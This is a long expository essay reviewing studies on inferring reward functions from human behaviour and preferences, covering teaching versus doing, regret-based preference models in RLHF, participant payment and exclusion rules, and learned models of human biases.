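An engineer building a machine that learns from people may not know whether they will teach it or ignore it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong guess does more damage. Their "robot" is the program that infers the reward. A literal robot interprets every path as that of someone simply doing the task, while a teaching-aware robot assumes that a teacher chose the path to inform a literal robot.

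In one of their examples, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a doer is equally likely to use either, whereas a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, and then sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal robot concludes that there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed, because a doer might have used the pavement anyway. A teaching-aware robot concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would otherwise have walked on it. This conclusion is correct if the person was teaching, but otherwise it is overconfident.

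Milli and Dragan proved a general ranking of the four pairings. Let U(person, robot) be how well a pairing does, for instance how often the robot identifies the true reward function. Then

U(teacher, teaching-aware) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(doer, literal) ≥ U(doer, teaching-aware)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- The teaching-aware robot is by definition the best possible response to a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as the literal robot.
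- The teacher is by definition someone whose behaviour serves a literal robot at least as well as a doer's does.
- The literal robot is by definition the best possible response to a doer, so with a doer it does at least as well as the teaching-aware robot.

The two mismatched pairings rank second and last, so treating a teacher as a doer is never worse than treating a doer as a teacher. The proof allows people to be irrational in many ways, as long as their attempts to teach do not make things worse for a literal robot. It assumes more of the robot, which must respond perfectly to how people actually behave, and no real program has a perfect model of people.

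### The literal robot wins with real teachers

Milli and Dragan then tested the four pairings on the paths that Ho and colleagues had collected. They used the teaching model from the 2018 paper with the same parameters. Each robot began with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, observed a path, and guessed the one it then rated most probable. The researchers could mark each guess right or wrong because they knew which colours lost points.

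As the proof predicts, treating doers as teachers gave significantly worse results than treating teachers as doers. But contrary to the predicted order at the top of the ranking, when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the reward slightly more often than the robot designed for teachers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that the literal robot did no worse. Even that is surprising, because the robot designed for teachers had what should have been the right model.

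When Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones who followed the teaching model exactly, the teaching-aware robot again performed better. Its poorer performance with real teachers therefore came from the ways they departed from the model. Testing with only simulated demonstrators would have led to choosing the wrong robot.

One possible explanation is that some people in the teaching group were not teaching. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of doers, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of teachers. They then simulated a group in which 70 per cent of people teach and the rest simply walk. The teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

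They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and doing from one step to the next. The model fit the group as a whole best when people taught on half of their steps. In simulations with that mixture, the teaching-aware robot was right 97 per cent of the time. When each simulated person instead had a mixture estimated from a real participant, the robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent. These estimates clustered towards the two extremes, so the group average describes few of the participants.

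Even a mixture with 1 per cent of one model and 99 per cent of the other fitted the teachers far better than either model alone. This probably has more to do with how researchers measure fit than with how teachers behave. Suppose the teaching model gives some step a probability of one in a million and the literal model gives it one in two. Adding 1 per cent of the literal model raises the probability to about one in 200, which is 5,000 times higher. A large gain in fit may therefore come from a few steps to which the pure model gave almost no probability.

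Milli and Dragan acknowledge that the mixtures do not fully explain the result. In their simulations, a teaching-aware robot that is right 90 per cent of the time would still have beaten the literal robot. Real teachers must depart from the model in other ways too. The experiment with three goals gives a small example. When the goal was in the far corner, people who were teaching often zigzagged towards it, perhaps to signal that they were heading straight there, and the 2016 model had not predicted this.

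The choice of parameters may also have put the teaching-aware robot at a disadvantage. In 2018, Ho and colleagues picked values that produced paths resembling people's, which is a looser procedure than estimating them from the data. In their 2020 analysis, model observers showed the same general pattern as human ones, who did slightly better when they interpreted the paths as teaching. That analysis scored the probability given to the right answer for each colour, whereas Milli and Dragan scored a single guess about all three colours at once. The literal robot's advantage with real teachers may therefore depend on the parameters or on the scoring. There is stronger evidence that treating doers as teachers is dangerous, because both the proof and the data support it.

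### Predicting behaviour and inferring rewards

Milli and Dragan found that giving the teaching-aware robot a better model of teachers did not improve its guesses. They used the step-by-step mixture, which predicted the teachers' paths much better than the original model did.

To explain how this can happen, they distinguish two ways of scoring a model. Both use a set of cases in which the researcher knows the true reward and has seen the behaviour. The predictive likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the behaviour when it is told the reward, multiplied over all the cases:

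Predictive likelihood = Π m(xᵢ | θᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the behaviour in case i, θᵢ is the true reward in that case, and m is the model. The inferential likelihood runs in the other direction. It is the probability that an observer who uses the model and Bayes' rule gives to the true reward after seeing the behaviour, again multiplied over all the cases:

Inferential likelihood = Π [ m(xᵢ | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / Σ m(xᵢ | θ) p(θ) ]

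where p(θ) is the probability of a reward before the observer has seen anything, and the sum runs over all the possible rewards.

Milli and Dragan give a nine-case example in which a model that is better by the first measure is worse by the second. The example has two possible rewards, A and B, and three possible behaviours. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred and the probability that each of two models assigns to it. I call one the matching model, because its probabilities equal the observed frequencies, and the other the skewed model.

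| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with reward A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cases with reward B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Matching model, reward A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Matching model, reward B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Skewed model, reward A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Skewed model, reward B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The matching model gives a probability of 2/3 to six of the nine cases and 1/3 to the other three, so its predictive likelihood is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033. The skewed model gives 2/3 to four cases and 1/3 to five, for a likelihood of about 0.0008. The matching model's likelihood is four times as high.

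The two models lead to different inferences only after behaviour 2. In both models, behaviour 1 occurs only with reward A and behaviour 3 only with reward B, so an observer using either model infers the reward correctly and with certainty in those six cases. Behaviour 2 occurred three times, once with A and twice with B. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for A and B, the matching model leaves them equal, and the inferential likelihood is (1/2)³ = 0.125. The skewed model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3, and the inferential likelihood is (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. The skewed model is therefore better for inferring the reward, even though it predicts behaviour less well.

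The paper prints the last figure as (1/3) × (2/3)³, which is a misprint, since behaviour 2 occurred only twice with reward B. The printed expression equals about 0.099, which is less than 0.125 and would contradict the claim.

The skewed model wins here because the observer starts by treating rewards A and B as equally likely, although B was the true reward in six of the nine cases. The skewed model happens to correct for this by exaggerating how often B leads to behaviour 2. If the observer had started with probabilities of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, the matching model would have scored 0.148 and the skewed model 0.128.

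Incorrect starting probabilities cannot explain the result with the coloured tiles. Each participant walked once under each of the eight reward functions, so equal starting probabilities were correct. But even with correct starting probabilities, a better predictor can be worse at inference if both models are wrong about something. Suppose walkers nearly always set off upwards, whatever the colours are worth. A model that captures this habit but ignores the colours may predict a large share of their steps, yet provide no information about the reward. A model that treats the first step as random but correctly describes how people avoid dangerous tiles may recover the reward much more often, even if it predicts fewer steps.

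This is compatible with the later proof by Hong and colleagues, which concerns only the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. The actual error can still rise while the limit falls.

Researchers could instead choose the model with the highest inferential likelihood. Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute, because the denominator sums over every possible reward. That sum is easy to compute for eight reward functions, but not for continuous weights on hundreds of features.

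It also requires cases in which somebody knows the true reward. Each factor in the inferential likelihood is the probability that the observer gives to the true reward, and the predictive likelihood, as Milli and Dragan define it, needs the true reward too. Without it, researchers can still check whether an inferred reward predicts further behaviour, but the teachers' paths give another reason not to rely on that check. The teaching model predicted these paths better than the literal model did, but the robot that used the teaching model recovered the reward no more often than the one that used the literal model.

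### The payment rule changed the model that fitted

The doers and teachers came from the same pool of workers, had the same training and walked the same grid under the same eight reward functions, but different rationality models described them. In their 2020 analysis, Ho and colleagues fitted each participant with a model of doing and with a larger model that added three parameters for teaching. Extra parameters always improve the fit somewhat, and three useless ones would give an average of about 3 on the test statistic they used. The teaching parameters greatly improved the fit for teachers, with an average of 13.5, but barely helped for doers, with an average of 3.5.

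A conference reviewer had asked whether the teachers were simply behaving more randomly, which the ordinary Boltzmann model could explain with a lower β. In the published 2016 paper, the researchers let that model be as noisy as necessary, and the teaching model still fitted the teachers' behaviour better.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the money from that of the instructions. Teachers expected a share of the learner's points, but they had also read instructions to show their partner which colours were safe, and many people would have tried to help without a bonus. A group with the same instructions but no bonus would have shown how much the payment added.

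The teachers can be described as having either a different reward from the doers or a different rationality model. In the 2018 model, the teachers are Boltzmann walkers who value being understood as well as points, so they pursue their reward in the same way as the doers and only the reward differs. An observer who wants to know only the values of the tiles has to treat the wish to be understood as part of how people choose. Both descriptions predict the same steps, so the choice between them depends on what the observer is trying to find out.

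Either way, a researcher who measured people's rationality model in the doing group and applied it to the teaching group would have used the wrong model of how the teachers' steps relate to the tiles. The paths contain some evidence of whether the walker is teaching. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that had to infer both the colours and whether the walker was teaching. It gave teaching a higher probability when it saw teachers' paths than when it saw doers' paths.

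Given how much people vary, Milli and Dragan instead suggest that engineers might do better to keep the robot simple and make it easier for people to teach. A literal robot already benefits when someone chooses to teach it, and it loses less than a teaching-aware robot when they don't.

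## The delivery van: testing models of human preference with a taught reward

People can also teach a program by watching two short clips of behaviour and saying which they prefer. This is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Companies use it to train chatbots, with pairs of replies instead of clips. The program searches for the reward function that best explains the answers. This requires a preference model, which is a rationality model that gives the probability that a person with a given reward function will prefer one clip to the other.

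Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubted the assumption, made in nearly all such work, that people tend to prefer the clip with more total reward. They taught people the reward function of a small driving game and asked them to compare clips of the game. They could then check which preference model predicted the answers and which recovered the reward function.

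### The game

The player drives a yellow van around a ten-by-ten grid, one square at a time. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the game. Every other move costs $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin worth $1, and others a roadblock that costs an extra $1. Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but driving back and forth over one makes no profit, because a coin at most covers the cost of moving onto its square.

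The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, read that their goal was to get the best financial outcome for the van. They learned the rules on practice maps that each introduced one or two features, then played two rounds on the map used in the experiment. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. They could choose either clip, call them the same, or answer "can't tell", which the researchers left out of the analysis. After further exclusions, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

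Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most squares. This made it a demanding test of their theory, which assumes that people can tell good moves from bad ones.

### Two ways to judge three moves

The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards in it. The partial-return model puts this sum into the Boltzmann formula:

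P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the partial returns of the two clips, and β is 1.

The alternative that Knox and colleagues proposed uses regret, which is how much the driving in the clip has cost compared with the best possible driving:

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

Here V is the most that the van could still earn from a given square. Low regret is good, so the formula becomes

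P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

This version of regret applies when each move has only one possible outcome, as in the van game. In games of chance, Knox and colleagues compare the expected value of each action with that of the best action available. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins.

Suppose the van is eight moves from the destination on ordinary road. The first seven moves cost $1 each and the last one earns $50, so V(start) is 43. In clip A, the van drives three squares the wrong way and ends on a coin. In clip B, it drives three squares towards the destination.

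| | Clip A: wrong way, one coin | Clip B: right way, no coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| V(end) | 40 | 46 |
| Regret | 43 − (−2 + 40) = 5 | 43 − (−3 + 46) = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer clip A, because of the coin. The regret model predicts that fewer than 1 per cent will, because the van in clip A has wasted $5. If both clips had started from the same square and continued to the end of the game, the two models would have made the same prediction.

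### How well each model predicted the answers

To measure predictive accuracy, Knox and colleagues gave each model the true reward and fitted a single number to scale that reward, which serves as β. They then calculated each model's loss on answers they had not used for fitting. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each answer, so lower is better. A model that always gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57.

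These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 56 per cent, so the regret model was better but far from good. The losses are high partly because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, and partly because none of these models can achieve a loss below 0.69 on a pair that the participant called the same.

The researchers also fitted a more flexible model, with separate weights for the value of the starting square, the partial return and the value of the final square. Regret corresponds to weights of −1, 1 and 1, and partial return to weights of 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights were in the proportions −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.55. Compared with the regret model, people gave almost full weight to the final square but only about half to the starting square, so they seem to have partly blamed the driver for starting in a bad position.

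### What the program learned

Knox and colleagues then hid the true reward and had a program infer it from the preferences. They calculated the best way to drive under the inferred reward and scored that driving by the true reward. Random driving scores 0, the best possible driving scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. This is a lenient test of how accurately the program inferred the reward, because an inferred reward can have the wrong numbers and still produce good driving.

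The researchers divided the human preferences into batches and inferred a reward from each. With about 180 preferences or more per batch, both models led to near-optimal driving every time. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often than the partial-return model. The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 random maps, in which each model learned from preferences it had generated itself. With 30 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving on 83 maps and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000 preferences, the counts were 96 and 91.

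The partial-return model's good results with large batches depended on a corrective second round of data collection. Knox and colleagues gathered 79 per cent of the preferences in the first round. When they used only those, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, which is far worse than driving at random.

This happened because both clips in each first-round pair had the same number of moves before the game ended. If we add $2 to the reward for every move, driving along an ordinary road earns $1 instead of costing $1. The partial return of every three-move clip rises by $6, but the difference between the two clips in a pair doesn't change, so neither does the model's prediction. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether driving costs or earns money. If it earns money, the best plan is to drive forever without delivering anything.

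The regret model avoids this problem because the added $2 changes which moves are mistakes. Heading straight for the destination would now be a mistake, so the model would predict different answers from the ones people gave.

In the second round, the researchers added pairs in which one van finished early and earned nothing afterwards. In these pairs, a constant added to every move no longer cancels out. They say they collected this round only to help the partial-return model. When they removed just the early-finish pairs, the model's score fell back to −12.7.

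Nobody could have guessed the size of this failure from the losses of 0.62 and 0.57. The researchers could measure it because they had written the reward themselves, and measuring it led them to a flaw they could fix. The flaw would have been obvious in this game anyway, because people want a delivery van to arrive, but a similar error might not be obvious in a less familiar task.

Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons made according to regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. A clip has zero regret only if every move in it is optimal, so the clips that people rank highest reveal the optimal moves. Comparisons made according to partial return do not have this guarantee. However, the proof assumes that people compare clips by regret, and the fitted weights show that these participants did so only roughly.

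### Making people fit the model

A preference model can also become more accurate if people change how they answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same van game to test three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model. They wanted to change how people turned the reward they had in mind into preferences, without changing the reward itself.

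In the first experiment, people compared clips, and some of them saw a number beside each clip. One group of 39 saw the partial return, another of 43 saw the regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. This was a proof of concept, because nobody can display these numbers when the true reward is unknown.

In the second, they used practice rounds and feedback to train people to calculate one of the two quantities and judge clips by it. Each group had ten people. In a follow-up, they gave new groups of ten the same training in the van game, but then asked for their preferences in a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth and the rewards have other values.

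The third experiment changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" A second group was asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage answers based on partial return. A third was asked which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage answers based on regret. Each group had nine people.

The table shows how often people chose the clip that each model ranks higher. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to steer towards that model.

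| | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four experiments, the control group's answers matched regret more often than partial return, which agrees with the 2022 result. Displaying the number moved people significantly towards both models, as did training in the same game. In the new game, training in partial return still had a large effect, but training in regret had none. Changing the question had a significant effect only for partial return.

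The smaller experiments need some caution because the statistical tests treat each of several hundred answers as a separate observation, although the answers came from only nine or ten people. One or two unusual people could therefore shift a group's result by more than the tests allow for.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think regret training failed to carry over because it was tiring. People had to work out the best route from the end of each clip to calculate regret, and then had to learn a second game. On a seven-point scale, they rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for people trained in partial return, and they were less confident that they could do the calculation. The researchers also point out that the control group already matched regret 73 per cent of the time in the new game, which left less room for improvement.

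The training results are harder to interpret than they look, because the trained groups answered a different question from the control group. They had to say which path had the highest "score so far", or the highest "biggest possible final score". Someone can answer either question correctly by doing arithmetic with the taught rewards and still prefer the other clip. This seems to have happened with partial return. When the researchers asked how often people agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, the average answer was 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret.

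An engineer may not mind, since it makes sense to ask about scores if a program can interpret those answers more easily than answers about preferences. But these participants had memorised a list of prices, and it is much less clear that people could add up the "score so far" of a conversation or a career, which have no such list.

Most of the changes also helped the program infer a reward that led to near-optimal driving. Regret training in the new game helped too, although it had not measurably changed how closely people followed the regret model. The exception was partial-return training in the van game. People who received it followed the partial-return model much more closely than the control group did, and the program used that same model, but it inferred a good reward less often.

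The probable cause is the flaw that Knox and colleagues found in 2022. This time the clips came from random moves, and too few pairs showed a van arriving early. The program did better when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons showing early arrivals. So training people to fit a model does not help if the available comparisons are not enough to determine the reward under that model.

A last experiment added chance to the van game through tunnels that send the van to a random place. With ten people per group, the researchers tried the earlier question about better decision-making and a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither moved people significantly towards the intended model. The new question was supposed to make people judge clips by how they turned out, luck included, but it moved them significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Designers evidently can't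 be sure how people will understand a question until they test it.

### Nobody received the fifty dollars

The dollars in the van game were imaginary. Knox and colleagues paid every participant a flat $5. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid flat fees of $5 for the first experiment, $7.50 for training and $3.75 for the changed question, all based on a rate of $15 an hour. Participants earned the same whichever clips they preferred, so the game's dollars were a taught reward and the experiments lacked what Vernon Smith called salience.

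A flat fee rewards speed, because someone who clicks at random for ten minutes earns as much as someone who studies the clips for twenty. Random clicking would raise the losses of both models without obviously favouring either, but judging the clips by whatever is easiest to see might favour the regret model. People can see at a glance whether a van is heading towards its destination, whereas adding up coins, bricks and roadblocks takes effort. Participants might have attended more to the small costs if they had been paid for careful answers, but neither study had a group paid this way.

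Without payment, it is also less certain that participants cared only about the van's finances. Smith warned that realistic labels can bring in people's own values, and "sheep" is such a label. Participants may have avoided the sheep partly because they didn't want to run one over, as well as to avoid the fictional $50 loss. Both motives lead to the same answers here, so the researchers can't tell how much of the avoidance came from the taught reward.

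These objections are easy to overstate. Most of Smith's early markets converged without cash, and the goal of the van game is easy to understand. The main finding of 2022 was that participants took into account where the van was heading, and it seems unlikely that paid participants would have ignored this.

Paying people for their preferences is harder than paying them for driving, because the experimenter has to decide what each preference earns, and that rule can induce a preference model as well as a reward. If participants receive the money collected in the clip they choose, their best strategy is to choose by partial return, and the experiment can no longer test whether people do this naturally. If they receive that money and then drive on from the end of the clip for real cash, they should choose by partial return plus the value of the final square, with no allowance for where the clip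 started.

One way around this would be to let a program learn from each person's answers, have it drive the van, and pay the person what the van earns. Participants would then have a reason to care about the true reward without being told how to compare clips. But they would also have a reason to teach, and in the experiment with coloured tiles, people who were teaching behaved differently. Knox and colleagues describe a general design in which researchers teach people a goal, pay them to pursue it, or both. When the experiment is about preferences, that choice could affect people's answers as well as the cost.

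### Removing the people who chose the sheep

The 2022 data include 50 of the original 143 people. Knox and colleagues removed 58 for low scores on a quiz about the rules, then another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. They took such a preference as a sign of inattention or poor understanding.

The quiz is easy to defend, since people can't pursue a reward they don't understand. The sheep rule is more troubling because it uses the assumed reward to decide whose answers count as evidence about that reward. It removed 41 per cent of the people who had shown that they knew the rules. Some of them may have made a careless mistake. Someone who makes a mistake on 5 per cent of such pairs and sees ten of them has a 40 per cent chance of making at least one.

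A rationality model is supposed to describe people's mistakes, so removing everyone who makes a certain mistake changes what the model has to explain. The remaining people will look more consistent than the full group, and a noise parameter fitted to them will be too high for the full group. The exclusion rule probably did not determine which of the two models did better, because both predict that people will avoid the sheep.

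Excluding the 35 people made the reward easier to recover. None of the remaining participants ever preferred a collision to no collision, so any reasonable method would learn from their answers that hitting sheep is bad. The researchers had in effect put this part of the true reward into the data themselves. They could have measured how much this mattered by repeating the analysis with the 35 people included.

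Exclusions also made the groups in the later study less comparable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a similar quiz and the same kind of sheep rule, and in every experiment after the first they replaced anyone they removed. In the training experiment they removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, presumably because learning to think about the best possible final score made people less likely to choose a collision. The control group therefore consisted of the more attentive half of its recruits, while the regret group included nearly everyone. The comparison probably understates how much regret training would help an ordinary participant.

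The researchers removed 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment, and they lost the record of how many they had removed from the first.

Researchers who study people's own values have no equivalent of the sheep rule. They can exclude people who fail an attention test, but someone who keeps choosing an outcome the researchers consider terrible may actually want it. In the van game, payment would have helped to distinguish inattention from a real preference. A person who understood the rules and repeatedly gave up real money to hit a sheep would show something about their own values, whereas in the unpaid game that choice cost nothing.

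### Robots and instructed preferences

In two robotics studies from 2026, researchers also told participants what to want and then treated the instruction as the true preference. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that searches for the most informative pairs of robot paths to show people. Twenty-five people on a university campus compared paths in two tasks. In one, a robot arm carried coffee across a table, and participants were told to prefer paths that avoided passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot moved through streets, and they were told to prefer paths that avoided asphalt. They also heard that routes over grass might use more energy.

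The researchers turned these instructions into numerical weights. For the delivery robot, the weights before scaling were −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length and −0.1 for paved and concrete surfaces. They then measured the correlation between rewards calculated with these weights and rewards calculated with the inferred weights. After six answers per person, the new method's median correlation was 0.97 for the coffee task and 0.78 for the delivery task. The two older methods did worse in both.

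The comparison between methods is informative because the same people used all three. The correlations are harder to interpret because the reward values are much more precise than the instructions. A request to avoid asphalt doesn't imply that asphalt is two and a half times as bad as grass. A participant who thought grass was nearly as bad as asphalt could follow the request faithfully and still lower the correlation.

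A few participants in the coffee task gave answers that led to rewards far from the assigned ones. Tung and colleagues suggest that these people may not have followed the instructions. That is plausible, but they may also have answered according to their own views, such as that nobody should carry hot coffee over a bowl of fruit. If so, the method may have inferred their preferences correctly and still scored low. Comparing the inferred reward with the assigned one can't distinguish this from a failure of the method.

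Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had a better reason for telling people what to want. They studied demonstrators who neglect part of a task because they can't attend to everything at once. Their model gives each feature of the task its own noise parameter:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

where φᵢ measures a feature of the path, such as the distance from a laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how reliably they attend to it. As with the walker on the six squares, behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward. Someone who often brings a mug close to the laptop may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright.

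The researchers told their 12 participants about all four goals: keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, and keep it away from the laptop and from people. They repeated the goals before each part of the experiment. This let them assume that no θᵢ was zero and therefore treat neglect of a feature as inattention. Participants then gave extra demonstrations by guiding a real robot arm. These improved the inferred reward by an average of 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot first named the feature its program was uncertain about, but made it worse by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations.

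The improvement is small, and it came from the explanation combined with a change to the program that gave the named feature more weight. The interpretation also depends on participants adopting the goals they were given. People told to protect a laptop may not care much about it, and may keep the mug away only when the robot mentions the laptop. In the data, this would look the same as forgetting. A bonus that shrank whenever the mug came near the laptop would give participants their own reason to care and make inattention a more convincing explanation.

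## Learning people's errors on known rewards and reusing them where rewards are unknown

If someone makes the same kinds of mistake in every task, researchers can measure those mistakes in tasks where they set the reward, then allow for them in tasks where the reward is unknown. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this with a neural network that learns the mistakes from data, without researchers having to list them in advance (*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, 2019).

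They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. Someone who had seen the same student misjudge other jobs whose goal was known would recognize the same mistake here.

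### Fit, freeze, infer

The method has four steps:

1. Record how a demonstrator behaves on many maps with known rewards.
2. Train a neural network to stand in for the demonstrator's planner. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy, and training adjusts its weights until this policy matches the demonstrator's.
3. Freeze the weights.
4. On a new map with unknown rewards, guess a reward function, feed it to the network and compare the resulting policy with the demonstrator's. Adjust the guess until the two match.

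Steps 2 and 4 solve these two problems, where "argmin" means the value that makes the loss smallest:

weights = argmin Σ loss(network(mapᵢ, rewardᵢ), policyᵢ)

reward = argmin loss(network(map, reward), policy)

As in the van game, a lower loss means the model gave the actual behaviour a higher probability. Step 2 adjusts the weights while the rewards stay fixed, and step 4 then keeps those weights and adjusts the reward instead.

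The known rewards rule out the odd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A planner that seeks the worst outcome or ignores the reward would fit badly in step 2. But the method assumes that the demonstrator plans in the same way on the new maps. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

They also tried a version that has no known rewards and assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect simulated agent, then used the real demonstrator's behaviour to adjust the network's weights and the estimated rewards together. The simulated agent only sets the starting weights, which can then change as much as the demonstrator's behaviour requires.

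That starting point was essential. When the network started from random weights, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 3 per cent of the available reward, even with a perfect demonstrator. Yet the same network and rewards predicted 72 per cent of the demonstrator's moves after the researchers rearranged the walls. An exact planning calculation predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 98 per cent of the available reward. So accurate prediction, even in new surroundings, is poor evidence that the inferred reward is right.

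### Twelve simulated demonstrators

The simulated demonstrators in this study moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator planned perfectly and five had a bias. The naive one meant to reach a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way. The sophisticated one foresaw this temptation and took a longer route to avoid the smaller reward. The short-sighted one considered only nearby rewards. Of the last two, one overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed and the other underestimated it. Each of the six had a version that always took the action it considered best and a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule.

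Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the reward it inferred and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table shows averages of their results.

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
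| Network, starts from near-optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planning, assumes near-perfect choices | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning from known rewards did best overall, but without noise it did no better on average than assuming perfect choices. With noise, most of its advantage over the Boltzmann assumption came from the two demonstrators who faced temptation. It obtained 98.5 per cent of the reward for the noisy naive demonstrator, compared with 77 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption. It did slightly worse than the Boltzmann assumption for the noisy overconfident demonstrator.

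Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a planner is much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network. They based this on the perfect demonstrator, for whom exact planning earned 98 per cent and the known-reward method 87 per cent. Their full results are more favourable to learning, because exact planning did very well with noiseless demonstrators but very badly with noisy ones, and real people are noisy. An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have beaten every method in the table, but the study did not include one.

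The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle to using the method with people. The network learned from 7,000 complete policies of a single demonstrator. Each policy gives an action for every open square, and at least half the squares were open, so the policies contain more than 680,000 choices. No participant will make that many, so researchers would have to pool data from many people, whose mistakes may differ.

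### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Step 4 runs an imperfect network backwards, which can add to its errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour. On the grids that Shah and colleagues designed, this method came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator.

The method also worked when the demonstrator was not attempting the task. In one simulation, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. Standard methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

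Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with enough data and a flexible enough network, their method approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the new behaviour and the new rewards come from the same distribution as the training data. This is a problem when training on paid tasks, because the experimenter decides which rewards appear in them. Suppose that mud loses points in nine-tenths of the paid tasks, and that a certain walk is equally likely whether or not mud loses points. After seeing this walk, the network will in effect treat mud as 90 per cent likely to be bad. That is correct for the next paid task, but it is not evidence of how people feel about mud. A planner fitted as Shah and colleagues propose avoids this particular error, because it describes how behaviour depends on the reward, not how common each reward is.

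### Mistakes can reveal what people want

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational demonstrator can reveal more about its reward than a perfectly rational one, if the observer has the right model of the irrationality.

Their ice grid has a large reward beyond a hole and a smaller one nearby. The rational walker always goes around the hole to the large reward, so the route doesn't show whether the small one has any value. The route of a walker who looks only five steps ahead does show this, because that walker goes to the small reward if it has any value and otherwise heads for the large one.

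A driving simulation gave the same result. An observer had to work out which of four reward functions a driver was following. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 25 per cent, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward function gave enough weight to speed. With this driver, the typical probability rose to 50 per cent.

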